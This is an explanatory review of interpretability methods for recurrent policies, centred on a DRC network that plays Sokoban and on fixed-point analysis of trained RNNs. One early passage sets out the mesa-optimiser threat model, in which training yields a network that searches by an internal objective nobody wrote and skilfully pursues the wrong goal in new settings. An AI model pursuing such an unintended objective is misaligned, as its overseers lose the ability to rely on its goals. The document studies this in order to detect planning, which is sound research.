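# Detecting internal planning in recurrent policies by analysing their dynamics

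## Recurrent policies, Sokoban and the network that plays it

A recurrent policy is a neural network that chooses actions and carries a memory, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Some recurrent policies trained only by reward become good at puzzles in which one careless move makes the puzzle unsolvable many moves later. There are two broad explanations for this. The network may plan its actions in advance, keep the plan in its hidden state and follow it. Or training may have given it a very large stock of good reflexes, each linking a pattern on the board to a move, without any internal representation of the future.

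In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent plans or has learned complex heuristics that merely look like planning. Watching it play rarely settles the question, since good enough heuristics produce the same moves as a plan. But the hidden state is a collection of numbers that changes by a fixed rule, so researchers can follow it through time, find where it comes to rest and edit it. It is hard to know whether such analysis can distinguish planning from heuristics. Researchers have studied this most closely in a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban.

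### Why the answer matters

An agent that plans its moves may cope with a layout unlike any in its training, whereas one that relies on learned reflexes does well only to the extent that new situations resemble old ones. A planning agent may also be easier to predict, because a plan held in its hidden state can be read before the agent acts on it. Starting from this idea in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Stephen Chung, Scott Niekum and David Krueger expect the internal computation of planning agents to carry more information about future actions than that of non-planning agents, whose activations may be little more than a summary of the current situation.

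The other reason comes from AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through possible networks, and it may produce a network that also searches, which they call a mesa-optimiser. Training selects this network by the base objective, which the programmers wrote, but the network selects its actions by a mesa-objective, which nobody wrote and which only had to give good results in training.

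Their example is a maze in which every door is red. An agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to head for doors or for red things, and both goals produce the same behaviour in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. The worry is that an agent's skill will carry over to a new setting without the intended goal.

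On this account, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, which behaviour alone cannot show. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did that. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a system that searches has a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Sokoban network is a real mesa-optimiser, based entirely on evidence from inside the network.

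### Recurrent policies and model-free training

An ordinary feedforward network maps the current observation to an action and keeps nothing. A recurrent policy updates its hidden state h at every step:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here x(t) is the observation at step t, and F is the computation that the network performs. The network's final part reads h(t+1) and assigns a probability to each available action. The weights inside F are fixed after training, so any difference in the network's output between move 3 and move 30 of a game comes from the observation or from h. If the network chooses a route at move 3 and is still following it at move 30, either h has stored the route or the network has recomputed it from the board at each step. Both are possible in Sokoban, because the whole board is visible at every step. Fixed-point analysis starts by holding x constant, so that F maps each hidden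 state to the next. Applying F repeatedly then shows whether the hidden state settles.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by reward. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the sum of future rewards grows. Rewards further off count for less: the Sokoban networks use a discount of 0.97 per step, so a reward of 10 that lies fifty steps ahead is worth about 2.2 now. Their training method is of the actor-critic type. The network produces action probabilities (the actor) and also an estimate of the discounted reward still to come (the critic). After an action, the algorithm compares what followed with the critic's estimate. In its simplest form the change to the weights is proportional to

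(return − estimate) × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

Training makes an action more probable in similar situations if it led to more reward than estimated, and less probable if it led to less. This training is model-free, so it doesn't give the network a simulator of the game, directly teach it what happens to a box when the player walks into it, or instruct it to compare possible futures.

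MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, by contrast learns a model of its environment and then searches with it (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). One learned function encodes past observations into a state. Another takes a state and a hypothetical action and returns the next state and the reward, and a third estimates from any state which moves are promising and how the game will go. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search calls these functions repeatedly to explore a tree of imagined continuations. In board games, MuZero ran 800 such simulations for every search. We know that MuZero plans because its designers wrote this search procedure into the program by hand.

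On Atari video games, the trained MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which means it took the moves its policy network proposed without any real search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of searching during training. Strong play is therefore weak evidence that a system plans while it plays.

### Sokoban

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s. The player moves through a warehouse of walls and floor squares, one square at a time, either up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if that square is free. The level is solved when every box is on a target square.

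Most of Sokoban's difficulty comes from the player being unable to pull boxes. A box in a corner stays there for good. A box against a wall can slide along it but cannot leave it until the wall ends, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it away. Filling the nearest target first may also block the only corridor to the others. A player who goes for the quickest visible gain can therefore make the level unsolvable early and keep moving for a long time afterwards. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban on boards of arbitrary size is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

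Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set up the version of the game that later work adopted. Random play almost never solves a level, so a reward for finishing alone would give the training algorithm nothing to work with. They therefore added intermediate rewards:

- −0.1 for every step, to favour quick solutions
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target
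- −1 for pushing a box off a target, so that the agent cannot collect the +1 over and over
- +10 for completing the level

With four boxes, a clean solution in 30 moves earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. An agent that places nothing and wanders until the limit of 120 steps ends up at −12. The bonus for finishing is large enough that solving the level is always the best policy, but the +1 for each box arrives sooner, and this is where short-sighted play gets its pull. (The later paper that introduced the network studied here prints the step penalty as 0.01, though it says it follows the earlier scheme. The replication that most of the analysis uses has 0.1.)

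The levels come from a generator that carves corridors out of a solid block by a random walk, places targets and the player, and puts a box on each target. It then plays the game backwards, pulling the boxes away, and keeps the position that scores highest on a rough measure of difficulty, which multiplies how far the boxes have moved by how often the player switched between them. Every level is solvable, because reversing the pulls gives a solution. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used this generator to make the public Boxoban collection, which has three grades of difficulty. Each level has 10 by 10 squares and four boxes, and the outer ring is always wall, so play takes place on the inner 8 by 8 squares.

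| Set | Which levels it contains | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Whatever the generator produces | 900,000 for training, 100,000 for testing |
| Medium | Fresh levels that a small recurrent network failed in ten attempts, with its memory reset at every step | 450,000 for training, 50,000 held out |
| Hard | Levels of the medium kind that a larger recurrent network, with its memory intact, also failed in ten attempts | 3,332 |

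The medium set consists of the levels that a network with no memory from one move to the next failed to solve. That network solved about 95% of the unfiltered set, so the medium set is a better place to look for planning.

### The DRC network

Weber and colleagues expected artificial players to need internal simulation, as people seem to. Their ordinary model-free agent solved under 60% of levels after a billion steps of training, and their agent with a learned simulator solved 85%. Two years later, Guez and colleagues reached 99% on the unfiltered test levels with a network that had no simulator or search procedure. They called the design Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. DRC(D, N) has D recurrent layers and runs through them N times for each action. Most later studies examine DRC(3,3).

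In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps on the unfiltered levels and released it. It solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the held-out medium levels.

1. The network receives the board as a tiny image with one coloured pixel per square, 10 by 10 in all.
2. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns each square's colour, together with its surroundings, into 32 numbers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so it treats a box in the top left exactly as it treats one in the bottom right.
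3. The encoded board goes to three convolutional LSTM layers in turn. An LSTM is a recurrent layer that uses learned gates to control what its memory keeps. Each layer here also receives the output of the layer before it and its own output from the previous pass.
4. The output of the last layer returns to the first, and the three layers run again on the same observation. Each such pass is a tick, and there are three ticks per action. The network thus applies nine recurrent layers in sequence before every move.
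5. After the third tick, a small fully connected network reads the last layer's output and produces the probabilities of the four moves, along with the critic's estimate.

Inside each recurrent layer there is a store called the cell, and an output computed from it:

cell = f ⊙ (old cell) + i ⊙ j

output = o ⊙ tanh(cell)

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. The layer computes f, i, j and o with 3 by 3 filters from the inputs listed in step 3. i carries new content, j controls how much of it enters the cell, f controls how much of the old cell remains, and o controls what the layer passes on. Pool-and-inject takes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and supplies a mixture of them to every square at the next tick. Without it, information would travel only one square each time a layer runs, or nine squares per action.

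In each layer, the cell state and the output each have 32 channels, and each channel is a 10 by 10 grid with one number per square of the board. The hidden state across the three layers contains 19,200 numbers, or 192 per square. The network has 1.29 million parameters, about 0.8 million of which are in the fully connected part that reads out the move. The recurrent core, where any planning would have to happen, is therefore quite small. Guez and colleagues reported about two million parameters for their version, but have since confirmed that some of their counts were typographical errors.

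The hidden state keeps the layout of the board because nothing in the recurrent core rearranges it. Each filter computes its output from a small neighbourhood and places it at the centre of that neighbourhood, and the channels never shrink. What the network stores at row 3, column 5 therefore tends to concern row 3, column 5 of the warehouse. The match is not exact, and Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) had to correct for channels that were offset by a few squares from the places they describe. A researcher can still lay a channel over the board and inspect it, whereas in most recurrent networks the hidden state is an unordered list of numbers.

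"The Sokoban network" refers to a few related networks. Bush and colleagues trained a separate DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps on an 8 by 8 board described by seven symbols per square instead of colours. Agreement between their findings and those on the released network is stronger evidence because the networks were trained separately and on different inputs.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues, for instance, ask of each square whether the agent will later push a box off it, and in which direction. They let the agent play a level to the end, which supplies the right answers, and then go back to the hidden states from earlier in the game. For each possible answer k (up, down, left, right or never) the probe computes a score

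score(k) = w(k) · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer's cell holds at that square and w(k) is a list of learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading. With five answers and 32 weights for each, the whole probe has 160 parameters. Its smallness is deliberate, since a large and flexible probe might solve the puzzle by itself and report a plan that the network never had. As a further check they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. If that one had done equally well, success on the hidden state would have meant very little.

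A probe that passes this check shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The direction of a future push is related to the positions of walls, targets and other boxes. If the network stores these positions, a probe may infer the direction from them just as accurately even when the network selects its moves using other information.

To close the gap, researchers intervene: they edit the activations and see whether behaviour changes in the way the reading predicts. If a direction in the hidden state really means "this box goes left", strengthening it should send the box left. Bush and colleagues add the probe's own weights w(k) to the activations at the chosen square. For comparison they add random vectors of similar size, because almost any disturbance will change some moves. Taufeeque and colleagues, in the 2024 study, make the smallest edit that raises the probe's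 score to a chosen level α:

g′ = g + w · max(0, α − w · g) / ‖w‖²

If the score is already above α, the edit does nothing. A low α may not change the agent's behaviour, while a high one can destabilise the network so that it acts at random. Other interventions set a channel to zero or alter the weights that connect two channels.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret than successful ones. When an edit based on a probe leaves behaviour unchanged, the network may be ignoring that information, or the probe may have found only an imprecise version of what the network uses. A probe is trained only to predict, so it will also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the ones that matter, and an edit along its direction is partly applied to the wrong channels. Taufeeque and colleagues give this as the reason why, in their 2025 study, editing individual channels steered the agent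 more reliably than editing along the earlier probes.

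## Finding fixed points in a trained network

Fixed-point analysis is easiest to follow on the smallest network that can remember anything, a single unit with the update

h′ = tanh(2h + x)

Here h is the current state, h′ is the next state and x is the input. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

### One unit that stores one bit

When x is held at 0, the update replaces h with tanh(2h). From h = 0.3, the state moves to 0.54, 0.79, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.96, then stays at about 0.957. This is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. The equation h = tanh(2h) has two other solutions, 0 and −0.957, which are also fixed points.

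The slope of the update at a fixed point determines whether the state returns after a small nudge. For this network, that slope is 2(1 − h²). At +0.957 and −0.957 it is about 0.17, so each step shrinks a small displacement to about a sixth of its size and the state returns. These two fixed points are therefore stable, and are called attractors. At 0 the slope is 2, so each step doubles a small displacement and the state moves away. The basin of attraction of +0.957 is the set of all positive starting states, and that of −0.957 is the set of all negative ones. The network can therefore store one bit, because without input it keeps the sign of its state indefinitely.

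Input flips the bit by changing the fixed points. As x rises from 0, the lower resting state moves up and the unstable point moves down. They meet at h = −0.707 when x reaches about 0.533, and beyond that value both disappear. The state then moves toward the upper resting state, the only one left, and once it is above 0 it stays positive when x returns to 0. The input has to last long enough for the state to get there. At x = 1 the flip takes three steps, and a single-step pulse has to exceed about 1.9. We therefore can't predict the effect of a brief input from the fixed points at constant input alone.

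Just above the threshold there is a slow point, a state that the update changes very little. At x = 0.55 the lower resting state no longer exists, but near h = −0.716 the state moves by less than 0.009 per step. A state that starts at −0.957 takes 26 steps to pass 0. In a ten-step task, the slow point therefore works as well as a true fixed point.

Two copies of the unit, each with its own input, store two bits and have nine fixed points. Four are attractors, one for each combination of bits. At the fixed point (0.957, 0), the first unit is at a stable point and the second is at its unstable point. A displacement of the first unit dies away, so that direction is stable, while a displacement of the second grows, so that direction is unstable. A fixed point with both kinds of direction is called a saddle. This saddle lies on the boundary between the basins of (0.957, 0.957) and (0.957, −0.957),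 and the state has to cross that boundary when the second bit flips.

Other networks store a quantity instead of a bit. Two units can do this with the updates h₁′ = h₁ + x and h₂′ = 0.5h₂. When x is 0, every state with h₂ = 0 is a fixed point. Displacements off this line halve at each step, while those along it remain. The fixed points therefore form a line attractor, and the position along it is the running total of the inputs.

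A network may also never settle at a fixed point. If the weight in the one-unit network is −2 instead of 2, the state ends up alternating between +0.957 and −0.957. This is a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that attracts nearby trajectories. The network's only fixed point is at 0, and nearby states move away from it. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, construct a system with two attracting cycles and no fixed points, so a search for fixed points finds nothing.

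### The search procedure

Nobody can solve for the fixed points of a network with hundreds of units on paper. Running the network until it settles finds attractors, and running it backwards finds points that repel in every direction, but neither finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed the method that most later work uses. They turn the search into the minimisation of one number. For a network that updates in steps, it is

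q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

F(h, x) − h is the change in the state over the next step, so q is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero exactly at fixed points.

1. Run the trained network on its task, record its hidden states and pick a random sample of them, often several hundred. The search starts from these because the interesting fixed points should lie near states that the network visits.
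2. Choose a value for x and keep it constant. If the task uses brief pulses, the usual choice is zero, the input between pulses. If a steady input tells the network what to do, x keeps that value, since the fixed points may not exist without it.
3. From each starting state, let an optimiser change h, with the weights untouched, until q stops falling.
4. Sort the results by their final q. A value at the level of numerical error marks a fixed point, and a minimum with a larger value marks a slow point.
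5. Remove duplicates. Many searches end at the same point up to rounding, so researchers group results that lie close together and keep one from each group.
6. Compute the Jacobian J at each remaining point. Its entry in row i and column j says how much unit i changes at the next step if unit j changes slightly now.

The cut-off in step 4 is a matter of judgement. Sussillo and Barak accepted slow points with q up to 10⁻⁴ in one task, while *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a fixed point only below 10⁻¹⁰.

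The slow points come out of the same minimisation because the slope of q is

gradient of q = (J − I)ᵀ (F(h, x) − h)

where I is the identity matrix. This is zero at a fixed point, but it can also be zero when the state is still moving, provided that J has an eigenvalue of 1. In the one-unit network at x = 0.55, the slope of the update is exactly 1 at h = −0.716, and q has its minimum there. Sussillo and Barak call such a leftover of a vanished fixed point a ghost.

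The eigenvalues of J do for a large network what the slope did for one unit. Each eigenvector of J is a direction in which a small displacement keeps its direction and is multiplied by the eigenvalue λ at every step. After t steps it has been multiplied by λᵗ. Writing the size of this factor as e^(−t/τ) gives the time constant for a shrinking displacement:

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

| Eigenvalue | What a small displacement does |
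|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves at each step (τ about 1.4 steps) |
| 0.99 | Fades slowly (τ about 100 steps) |
| 1 | Stays as it is, to a first approximation |
| 2 | Doubles at each step |
| −0.5 | Halves at each step and switches sides |
| Complex pair of size 0.9 | Spirals inwards, losing a tenth of its size per step |

The search may miss fixed points because it starts from only a sample of states. Networks with piecewise-linear units allow better guarantees, since each region of their state space has its own linear equation, which can be solved exactly. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that all the fixed points of such a network can be found with an amount of computation polynomial in the number of units, if the rank of its connection matrix is fixed. This proof does not cover the DRC network that plays Sokoban, which has smooth gates and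 a tanh. The DRC network's size is also a problem, because its hidden state has 19,200 numbers and the full Jacobian therefore has about 369 million entries.

### When the linear picture can be trusted

Reading behaviour from eigenvalues replaces the network near a fixed point h* with a linear system:

F(h* + δ, x) ≈ h* + Jδ

The Hartman-Grobman theorem justifies using a linear approximation to study a network near a fixed point. By this theorem, a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation in some region around a hyperbolic fixed point (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021, *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*). In a network that updates in steps, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the Jacobian at that point has an absolute value of exactly 1. The theorem doesn't specify how large the region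 is.

Without this condition, the linear approximation can be wrong. For example, the network h′ = tanh(h) has a slope of exactly 1 at 0, so the approximation predicts that a state of 0.5 will stay at 0.5, but the state drifts towards 0 and reaches about 0.12 after a hundred steps. Line attractors, a common kind of memory, also have an eigenvalue of 1, so the theorem does not apply to them. Smith and colleagues say that this has not been a major problem in practice.

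Slow points need a separate argument because the theorem applies only to fixed points. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to be larger than both the leftover drift, which rules out very small displacements from the slow point, and the quadratic term, which rules out large ones.

A linear approximation around a fixed point can sometimes describe the dynamics surprisingly far from that point. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For every frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the network's state follows. The state never came near this point, but the frequency predicted by the unstable eigenvalues there agreed very well with that of the wave. Along all 51 loops, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term. They could find these fixed points only by keeping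 the frequency input on during the search.

If every eigenvalue is below 1 in size, a displacement eventually dies away, but it may grow first. Suppose J has 0.5 in both diagonal entries, 10 in the upper right and 0 in the lower left, so that both eigenvalues are 0.5. A displacement of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5) after one step, about ten times as large, and only then begins to shrink. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, found such growth in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that processes an image for 50 internal steps before classifying it. At the fixed points, the map stretched some directions by a median factor of 3.2, and by up to 74. The largest eigenvalue had a median size of only 0.15, which alone would suggest that displacements fade almost at once.

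Hannagan's study also shows a limitation of holding the input constant. The machine's attention and its record of past activity change at every step, and Hannagan froze both to obtain a fixed map. The frozen map had a single attractor wherever the search converged, with no sign of a second basin. But when the machine runs normally, this attractor moves at every step and the state never reaches it. The state's average distance was 5.9 from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. Similarly, every move in Sokoban changes the board and may move the fixed points. An attractor for one board is where the network would settle if it kept receiving that board as input, but the agent may act long before then.

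### The 3-bit flip-flop

The method became known through a memory task, for which Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally pulses to +1 or −1, and the matching output must show the sign of that input's last pulse, regardless of the other two inputs. The network therefore has to remember one of eight combinations of signs. Training rewarded only correct outputs and did not specify how the network should store the combination.

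The search started from 600 states recorded while the network switched between memories, and it found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and trajectories that started just off a saddle went to one of the memories on either side. Only 12 pairs of memories differ by one bit, so some pairs had more than one saddle between them. Hand-designed networks that store eight patterns don't have these extra saddles.

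To check that the network uses the saddles, they took one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and varied the size of the pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to the saddle before falling back, until a pulse was large enough to make it cross over and settle in the new memory. This is much better evidence than the map alone, because it ties a feature of the map to a change in behaviour. The network works like three copies of the one-unit network, each with a boundary that the input has to push the state across.

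In another task from the same paper, the trained network relied on slow points. The 100-unit network had to report the average of the last two pulses, which could take any value, so it had to remember two continuous quantities. An exact solution would be a plane of fixed points. The trained network had only two fixed points and instead stored the quantities on a curved sheet of slow points, which a search for exact fixed points alone would have missed. The state drifted along this sheet so slowly that the drift hardly mattered during a trial, which lasted about 30 seconds of simulated time.

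### A running tally of sentiment

Six years later, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a more realistic problem in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained networks to read a review one word at a time and decide whether it is positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. With the input at zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a curved line in the space of hidden states. The line ran along the direction the network uses to compute its output. Positive words such as "amazing" moved the state towards one end, negative words moved it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

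The linear approximation explains how this works. If a word x arrives near a fixed point, its effect on the hidden state k words later is approximately

sum over a of λₐᵏ · rₐ · (ℓₐ · J_inp x)

A second Jacobian, J_inp, describes how the input changes the hidden state. For each eigenvalue λₐ, the vector ℓₐ measures how much of a word's effect enters that mode, rₐ is the direction in which the effect is stored, and λₐᵏ is the fraction left after k more words. In the slowest mode, ℓ separated positive from negative words and r pointed along the line. This mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words, while the next two had about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the end of such a review, the slowest mode still holds about 84% of the first word's effect, while a mode with a time constant of 100 holds about 17%, so the network is mostly counting positive and negative words.

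Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same arrangement in four types of recurrent network and three collections of reviews, though this doesn't establish whether such agreement holds more generally. They also tested the linear approximation, whose error was only about 10% from one word to the next. Over a whole review, however, the errors built up, so the approximation's trajectory separated from the real network's and it classified reviews much less accurately.

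The network also used word order, which the line attractor doesn't explain. A pure word count would treat "not bad" as two separate words. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words of each review, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, close to the level of a simple word-counting model. They then looked for words that change how the network responds to the next word. "Not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, and it takes five to ten steps to return. During that time, "not" weakens the effect of the next positive or negative word. These excursions are not visible in the usual picture of the line attractor because they don't show up in the two directions that contain most of the hidden state's variation.

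The resting states showed what the sentiment network stored, but part of the computation happened while the state was away from them. A network could likewise compute a route while its state is briefly away from rest and keep only the result in its resting state, so examining only resting states could miss the planning.

### Adding boundaries, routes and better approximations

Later methods try to repair particular weaknesses. One is that the original search gives a set of fixed points without saying which of them to use for a given state. Smith and colleagues train a second system alongside the recurrent network to deal with this. An extra network E takes the current state a and proposes a nearby point e that should be a fixed or slow point. The second system then makes a linear update around e:

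a′ = e + J(e)(a − e) + J_inp(e)(x − x*)

Here x* is the constant input used for the search. Both Jacobians come from the recurrent network, and training penalises the pair when e is not close to a fixed point or when the two systems' states drift apart. The result is called a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system because it switches between linear approximations as the state moves. On a version of the 3-bit memory task, it followed whole trajectories with much less error than the standard method, which had to restart from the true state at every step.

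However, joint training can change the network. In the memory task, the jointly trained network had a different arrangement of fixed points from an ordinary one, even when Smith and colleagues started joint training from an ordinary network's finished weights. In a task that required adding up one of two noisy signals, the arrangement hardly changed. The method is therefore more useful for building a network that is easy to analyse than for explaining an existing agent.

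Fixed points alone also don't show how hard it is to move from one to another. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) draw the map as a graph, with attractors as nodes and possible switches as arrows. Each arrow has an excitability threshold, the smallest push that takes the state from one attractor into the basin of the other. In the one-unit network at x = 0, the threshold is 0.957 in both directions. In a large network, the smallest push out of a basin may be in a direction that no input pushes, so they also compute the threshold using only the directions that inputs can reach.

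They used the graph to explain mistakes. One of their 500-unit networks performed a 2-bit flip-flop task well on average but occasionally gave visibly wrong outputs. Its graph contained two attractors that the task did not require. One of them produced the output (−0.84, −0.40) where the correct answer was (−1, −1), and an error in the recorded run occurred when the network's state switched into that attractor. From the average error alone, they could have learned only that the network was sometimes slightly off.

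Researchers can also compute the boundaries between basins directly. A boundary is formed by the states that flow into a saddle, and Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, traced this set through each linear region of a piecewise-linear network. In a 15-unit network trained to choose between two options, the attractors for the two choices lay 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so neither choice was much easier to overturn than the other. Dabholkar and Barak instead trained a separate neural network to output zero on the boundary, and tested this method on a 64-unit memory network. In a smaller network, they found that a push straight towards the desired attractor could fail where a push of the same size towards the nearest part of the boundary succeeded. An intervention on a planning network could fail for the same reason, even if the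 researcher has correctly identified the state that represents the other plan.

### What the map says about memory

A map of this kind shows which memory states a network can hold while its input stays constant, and how inputs move it between them. The flip-flop's attractors record the last pulse on each input, and the position on the sentiment line records the balance of the words so far. A plan, by contrast, represents a sequence of future actions or their effects, and a fixed point's position and eigenvalues don't reveal what the state represents. If the Sokoban network settled while the board stayed unchanged, the resting state might contain a route for the boxes, or only the positions of the walls and boxes and an estimate of the reward to come. Telling these apart takes probes and interventions that connect the resting state to the agent's later moves.

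## Whether the dynamics identify the computation

Sussillo and Barak found eight attractors in a network that had to hold eight memories, and they concluded that the network remembers by resting in one of them. Most fixed-point work similarly assumes that finding the attractors and the paths between them reveals the algorithm. Smith and colleagues treat this inference as a hypothesis. They propose that the linear dynamics around fixed and slow points describe well how a trained network solves its task, but they add that this approach is not guaranteed to succeed.

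We can infer a network's computation from its attractors only if their arrangement depends on how the network solves the task, rather than on incidental details such as its size or starting weights. The network must also use those attractors to produce its output, and the important part of the computation must happen at or near them. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

### The same arrangement in thousands of networks

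The best support for the inference comes from *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, the group behind the sentiment study. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: Sussillo and Barak's 3-bit flip-flop and sine-wave tasks, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. The networks had four designs (a plain recurrent network, the LSTM and two other gated types), two activation functions, three sizes from 64 to 256 units and four strengths of penalty on large weights. Each of the 96 combinations had 30 random starts.

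To compare the geometry of two networks, they gave both the same inputs and kept the directions that held about 95% of the variation in each network's activity. They then looked for linear transformations that made the two networks' activity correlate as strongly as possible. To compare the arrangement of fixed points in the flip-flop, they started each network 100 times close to each fixed point and recorded where it went. They used these runs to build a graph in which each arrow is labelled with the probability of moving from one fixed point to another.

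The flip-flop networks formed separate clusters by design and activation function when compared by geometry, but their graphs were all very similar, with eight stable fixed points and saddles between them. In the sine task, networks of every design had a single fixed point for each frequency, in the middle of that frequency's loop. In the adding task, every design had an approximate line attractor, but plain networks added along one direction and gated networks along many. Geometry was also a poor guide to function, since on the adding task an untrained network could be more similar to a trained one than two trained networks with different activation functions were to each other.

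This is good evidence that the arrangement is less accidental than the geometry. However, the graph comparison needs equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks that did not have the most common number. These were under 10% of the total, but they are the ones most likely to have solved the task differently. The tasks also leave little room for different solutions. The simplest way to keep eight memories for an unpredictable time is to have eight fixed points. Sokoban does not require a network to keep memories in this way, because the board is always visible.

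### Comparing dynamics without finding fixed points

Dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, avoids the need for equal numbers of fixed points by not searching for them at all. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, describe the procedure:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record their hidden states.
2. Join each state to the states just before it, to make one long vector. A rule that is nonlinear in the current state can be close to linear in this longer description.
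3. For each network, fit the matrix A that best predicts the next vector from the current one.
4. Rotate or reflect one matrix until it matches the other as closely as possible. The mismatch that remains is the distance:

d(A₁, A₂) = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

In dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), C can be any rotation or reflection. On 240 flip-flop networks of various designs, the DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier given only these distances identified a network's design at close to chance. The same classifier did well with distances based on geometry. DSA also separated three decision-making systems, which had two attractors, a line attractor and a single resting point respectively, even though Ostrow and colleagues had tuned the inputs to make the systems' average trajectories coincide. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a version of the measure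 that needs less computation.

But a DSA distance is hard to interpret. In the strict sense, two systems F and G have the same dynamics if some one-to-one relabelling φ of the states turns one into the other:

φ(F(h)) = G(φ(h))

Two systems are topologically conjugate if a continuous, reversible relabelling of states turns one into the other. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) point out that such a relabelling need not act as a rotation on the matrices fitted by dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), and that a rotation need not correspond to any relabelling. They took a simple system that contracts towards one point and relabelled its states along a smooth curve. The dynamics were the same by construction, yet the scaled DSA distance rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. Their own measure stayed below about 0.08, but they had specified which family of relabellings to search, and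 nobody knows that family for a trained network. So DSA distance doesn't establish whether two networks perform the same computation.

### How much solutions vary

With that caution, DSA is still useful for measuring trends across many networks. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied it to 3,400 plain recurrent networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. "Solution degeneracy" is their term for networks performing a task equally well with different internal solutions. The tasks were the flip-flop, sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. In each setting they trained 50 networks to about the same error, then measured how much the networks differed.

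| What they increased | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the task | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| How far training reshaped the network's internal features | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Size of the network | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights | Fell | Fell | Fell |

The effect of complexity is encouraging for studies of a single Sokoban network, since Sokoban is much harder than these tasks. But Huang and colleagues made their tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. A puzzle that allows many strategies may not narrow the range of dynamics in the same way.

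When training reshaped the features more, networks became more alike on familiar trials and less alike on trials twice as long. This matters for planning because a planner and a collection of reflexes should behave differently in unfamiliar situations. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) also used extrapolation tests to reveal differences between networks trained on the same task, and linked those differences to particular features of their dynamics.

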